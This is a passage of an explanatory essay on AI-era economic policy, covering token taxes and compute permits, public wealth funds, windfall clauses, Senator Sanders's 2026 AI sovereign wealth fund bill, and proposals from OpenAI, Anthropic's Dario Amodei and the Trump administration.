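The best thing to tax may change over time. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, could reduce inequality while AI software earns a large share of income. Once software is abundant, the computers and robots that run it become the scarce input and earn nearly all the income, so a token tax loses its effect. The scenario *AI 2040* instead proposes auctioning permits to build robots and computing capacity. Companies would have to buy the permits before building anything, so the charge would be harder to evade than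 a later tax.

Politics may be a better reason to act early. Owners could use their wealth to fight a tax, as the early winners from post-communist reforms fought further reform. Neither Wossnig nor Growiec and colleagues model this. RAND's simulations of rival blocs also suggest that late action usually fails once AI progress reinforces itself.

### Acting before the winners are known

Early action can itself reduce output. In a version of Wossnig's simulation where companies supply less AI when profits from it are taxed, output falls to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level. Wossnig regards the size of this loss as only indicative, but even half that loss would leave much less to redistribute.

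A government could also tax or buy the wrong companies. A fund that held only AI developers might miss most of the gains if those gains went to others, as happened with the railways. A fund that owned part of every company would not need to predict the winners.

Korinek and Lockwood favour shared ownership as preparation partly because it works as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the public's shares earn modest returns and the government can still tax wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares probably become far more valuable just as revenue from wage taxes collapses. Companies could also sign windfall clauses, which commit them in advance to share exceptional profits. These clauses cost a company little unless it earns such profits, but signing is voluntary, and the companies that expect to earn them may have the least reason to sign.

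A public fund can get more shares for its money by buying early. Anthropic's value rose about eightfold in the 14 months before its flotation, so a fund that bought at the start of that period would have received several times as many shares as one that spent the same amount at the flotation. But nobody could be sure of that rise in advance, and a fund that paid market prices for every promising company would also have bought many failures.

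### Proposals in the United States

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50 per cent stake in the country's largest AI companies. According to his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the companies would pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and distributing 5 per cent of it each year would give every American just over $1,000 annually. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million and that the fund could never sell its shares.

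The payments would therefore have to come from company dividends, but Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. At its first-day value of $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would have to pay shareholders almost $90 billion a year to support a 5 per cent distribution.

The bill would greatly change the starting distribution, and the fund's voting shares would give the public a say in how companies used AI. The bill would do less about the difference in how fast wealth grows, because citizens would probably spend much of their $1,000, while rich shareholders could reinvest their dividends and gradually buy more of the rest of the economy.

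In Korinek and Lockwood's analysis, a single unexpected tax on existing wealth does not discourage investment, but investors may fear that the government will repeat it. The bill could create a similar problem for young companies. Thomson Reuters reports that large companies would have to separate their AI business from their other activities within 90 days of the law's passage, or within 90 days of meeting its definition of an AI company if they do so later. If the share tax also applied to companies that met the definition later, a start-up's founders would expect to lose half their stake once sales passed $200 million. The bill contains rules against moving abroad to avoid the tax, but some founders might start their companies there.

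When Sanders introduced the bill, Roll Call considered it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no official cosponsors.

AI companies have made milder proposals. OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including those who own no investments. The company has also reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave that much, the same 5 per cent distribution would pay each American about $100 a year.

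In an essay that June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that if AI greatly and permanently reduces the demand for labour, he thinks much of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. In that case, he suggests funding a basic income through taxes on relevant companies or higher taxes on capital gains, and he also mentions universal capital accounts. Waiting for clear evidence of displacement would avoid an unnecessary tax, but owners could become much richer and more influential in the meantime.

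President Trump also likes the idea of public ownership. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that making the public a partner in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". Fortune reported in June that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, supported a public wealth fund, while his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Bessent's version is closer to universal basic capital. The White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use the stake.

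One objection to all these plans is that the government would regulate companies whose profits it shared. If a safety rule lowered the value of the companies in Sanders's fund by 10 per cent, the fund would lose about $700 billion, or roughly $2,000 per American. Voters who relied on its payments might oppose the rule. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want public investment as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. Sanders's bill would forbid the fund from bailing out AI companies, but the government might still rescue them with other money.

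Whoever controlled the fund could also become extremely powerful. Under Sanders's bill, the president would choose its seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If one faction controlled all these institutions, it could use the public's shares to direct the country's most powerful AI companies. The fund would then make incomes more equal but concentrate power further.

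Universal basic capital would be harder to capture, because a government would have to take shares from millions of citizens. A government that controlled the police and the share register could still do it. As a compromise, the fund could hold the shares while each citizen voted an equal part of them. That would make it harder for a faction to take over the votes, but also harder for the public to block a company's decision, which is one of the main things Sanders wants the fund to do.
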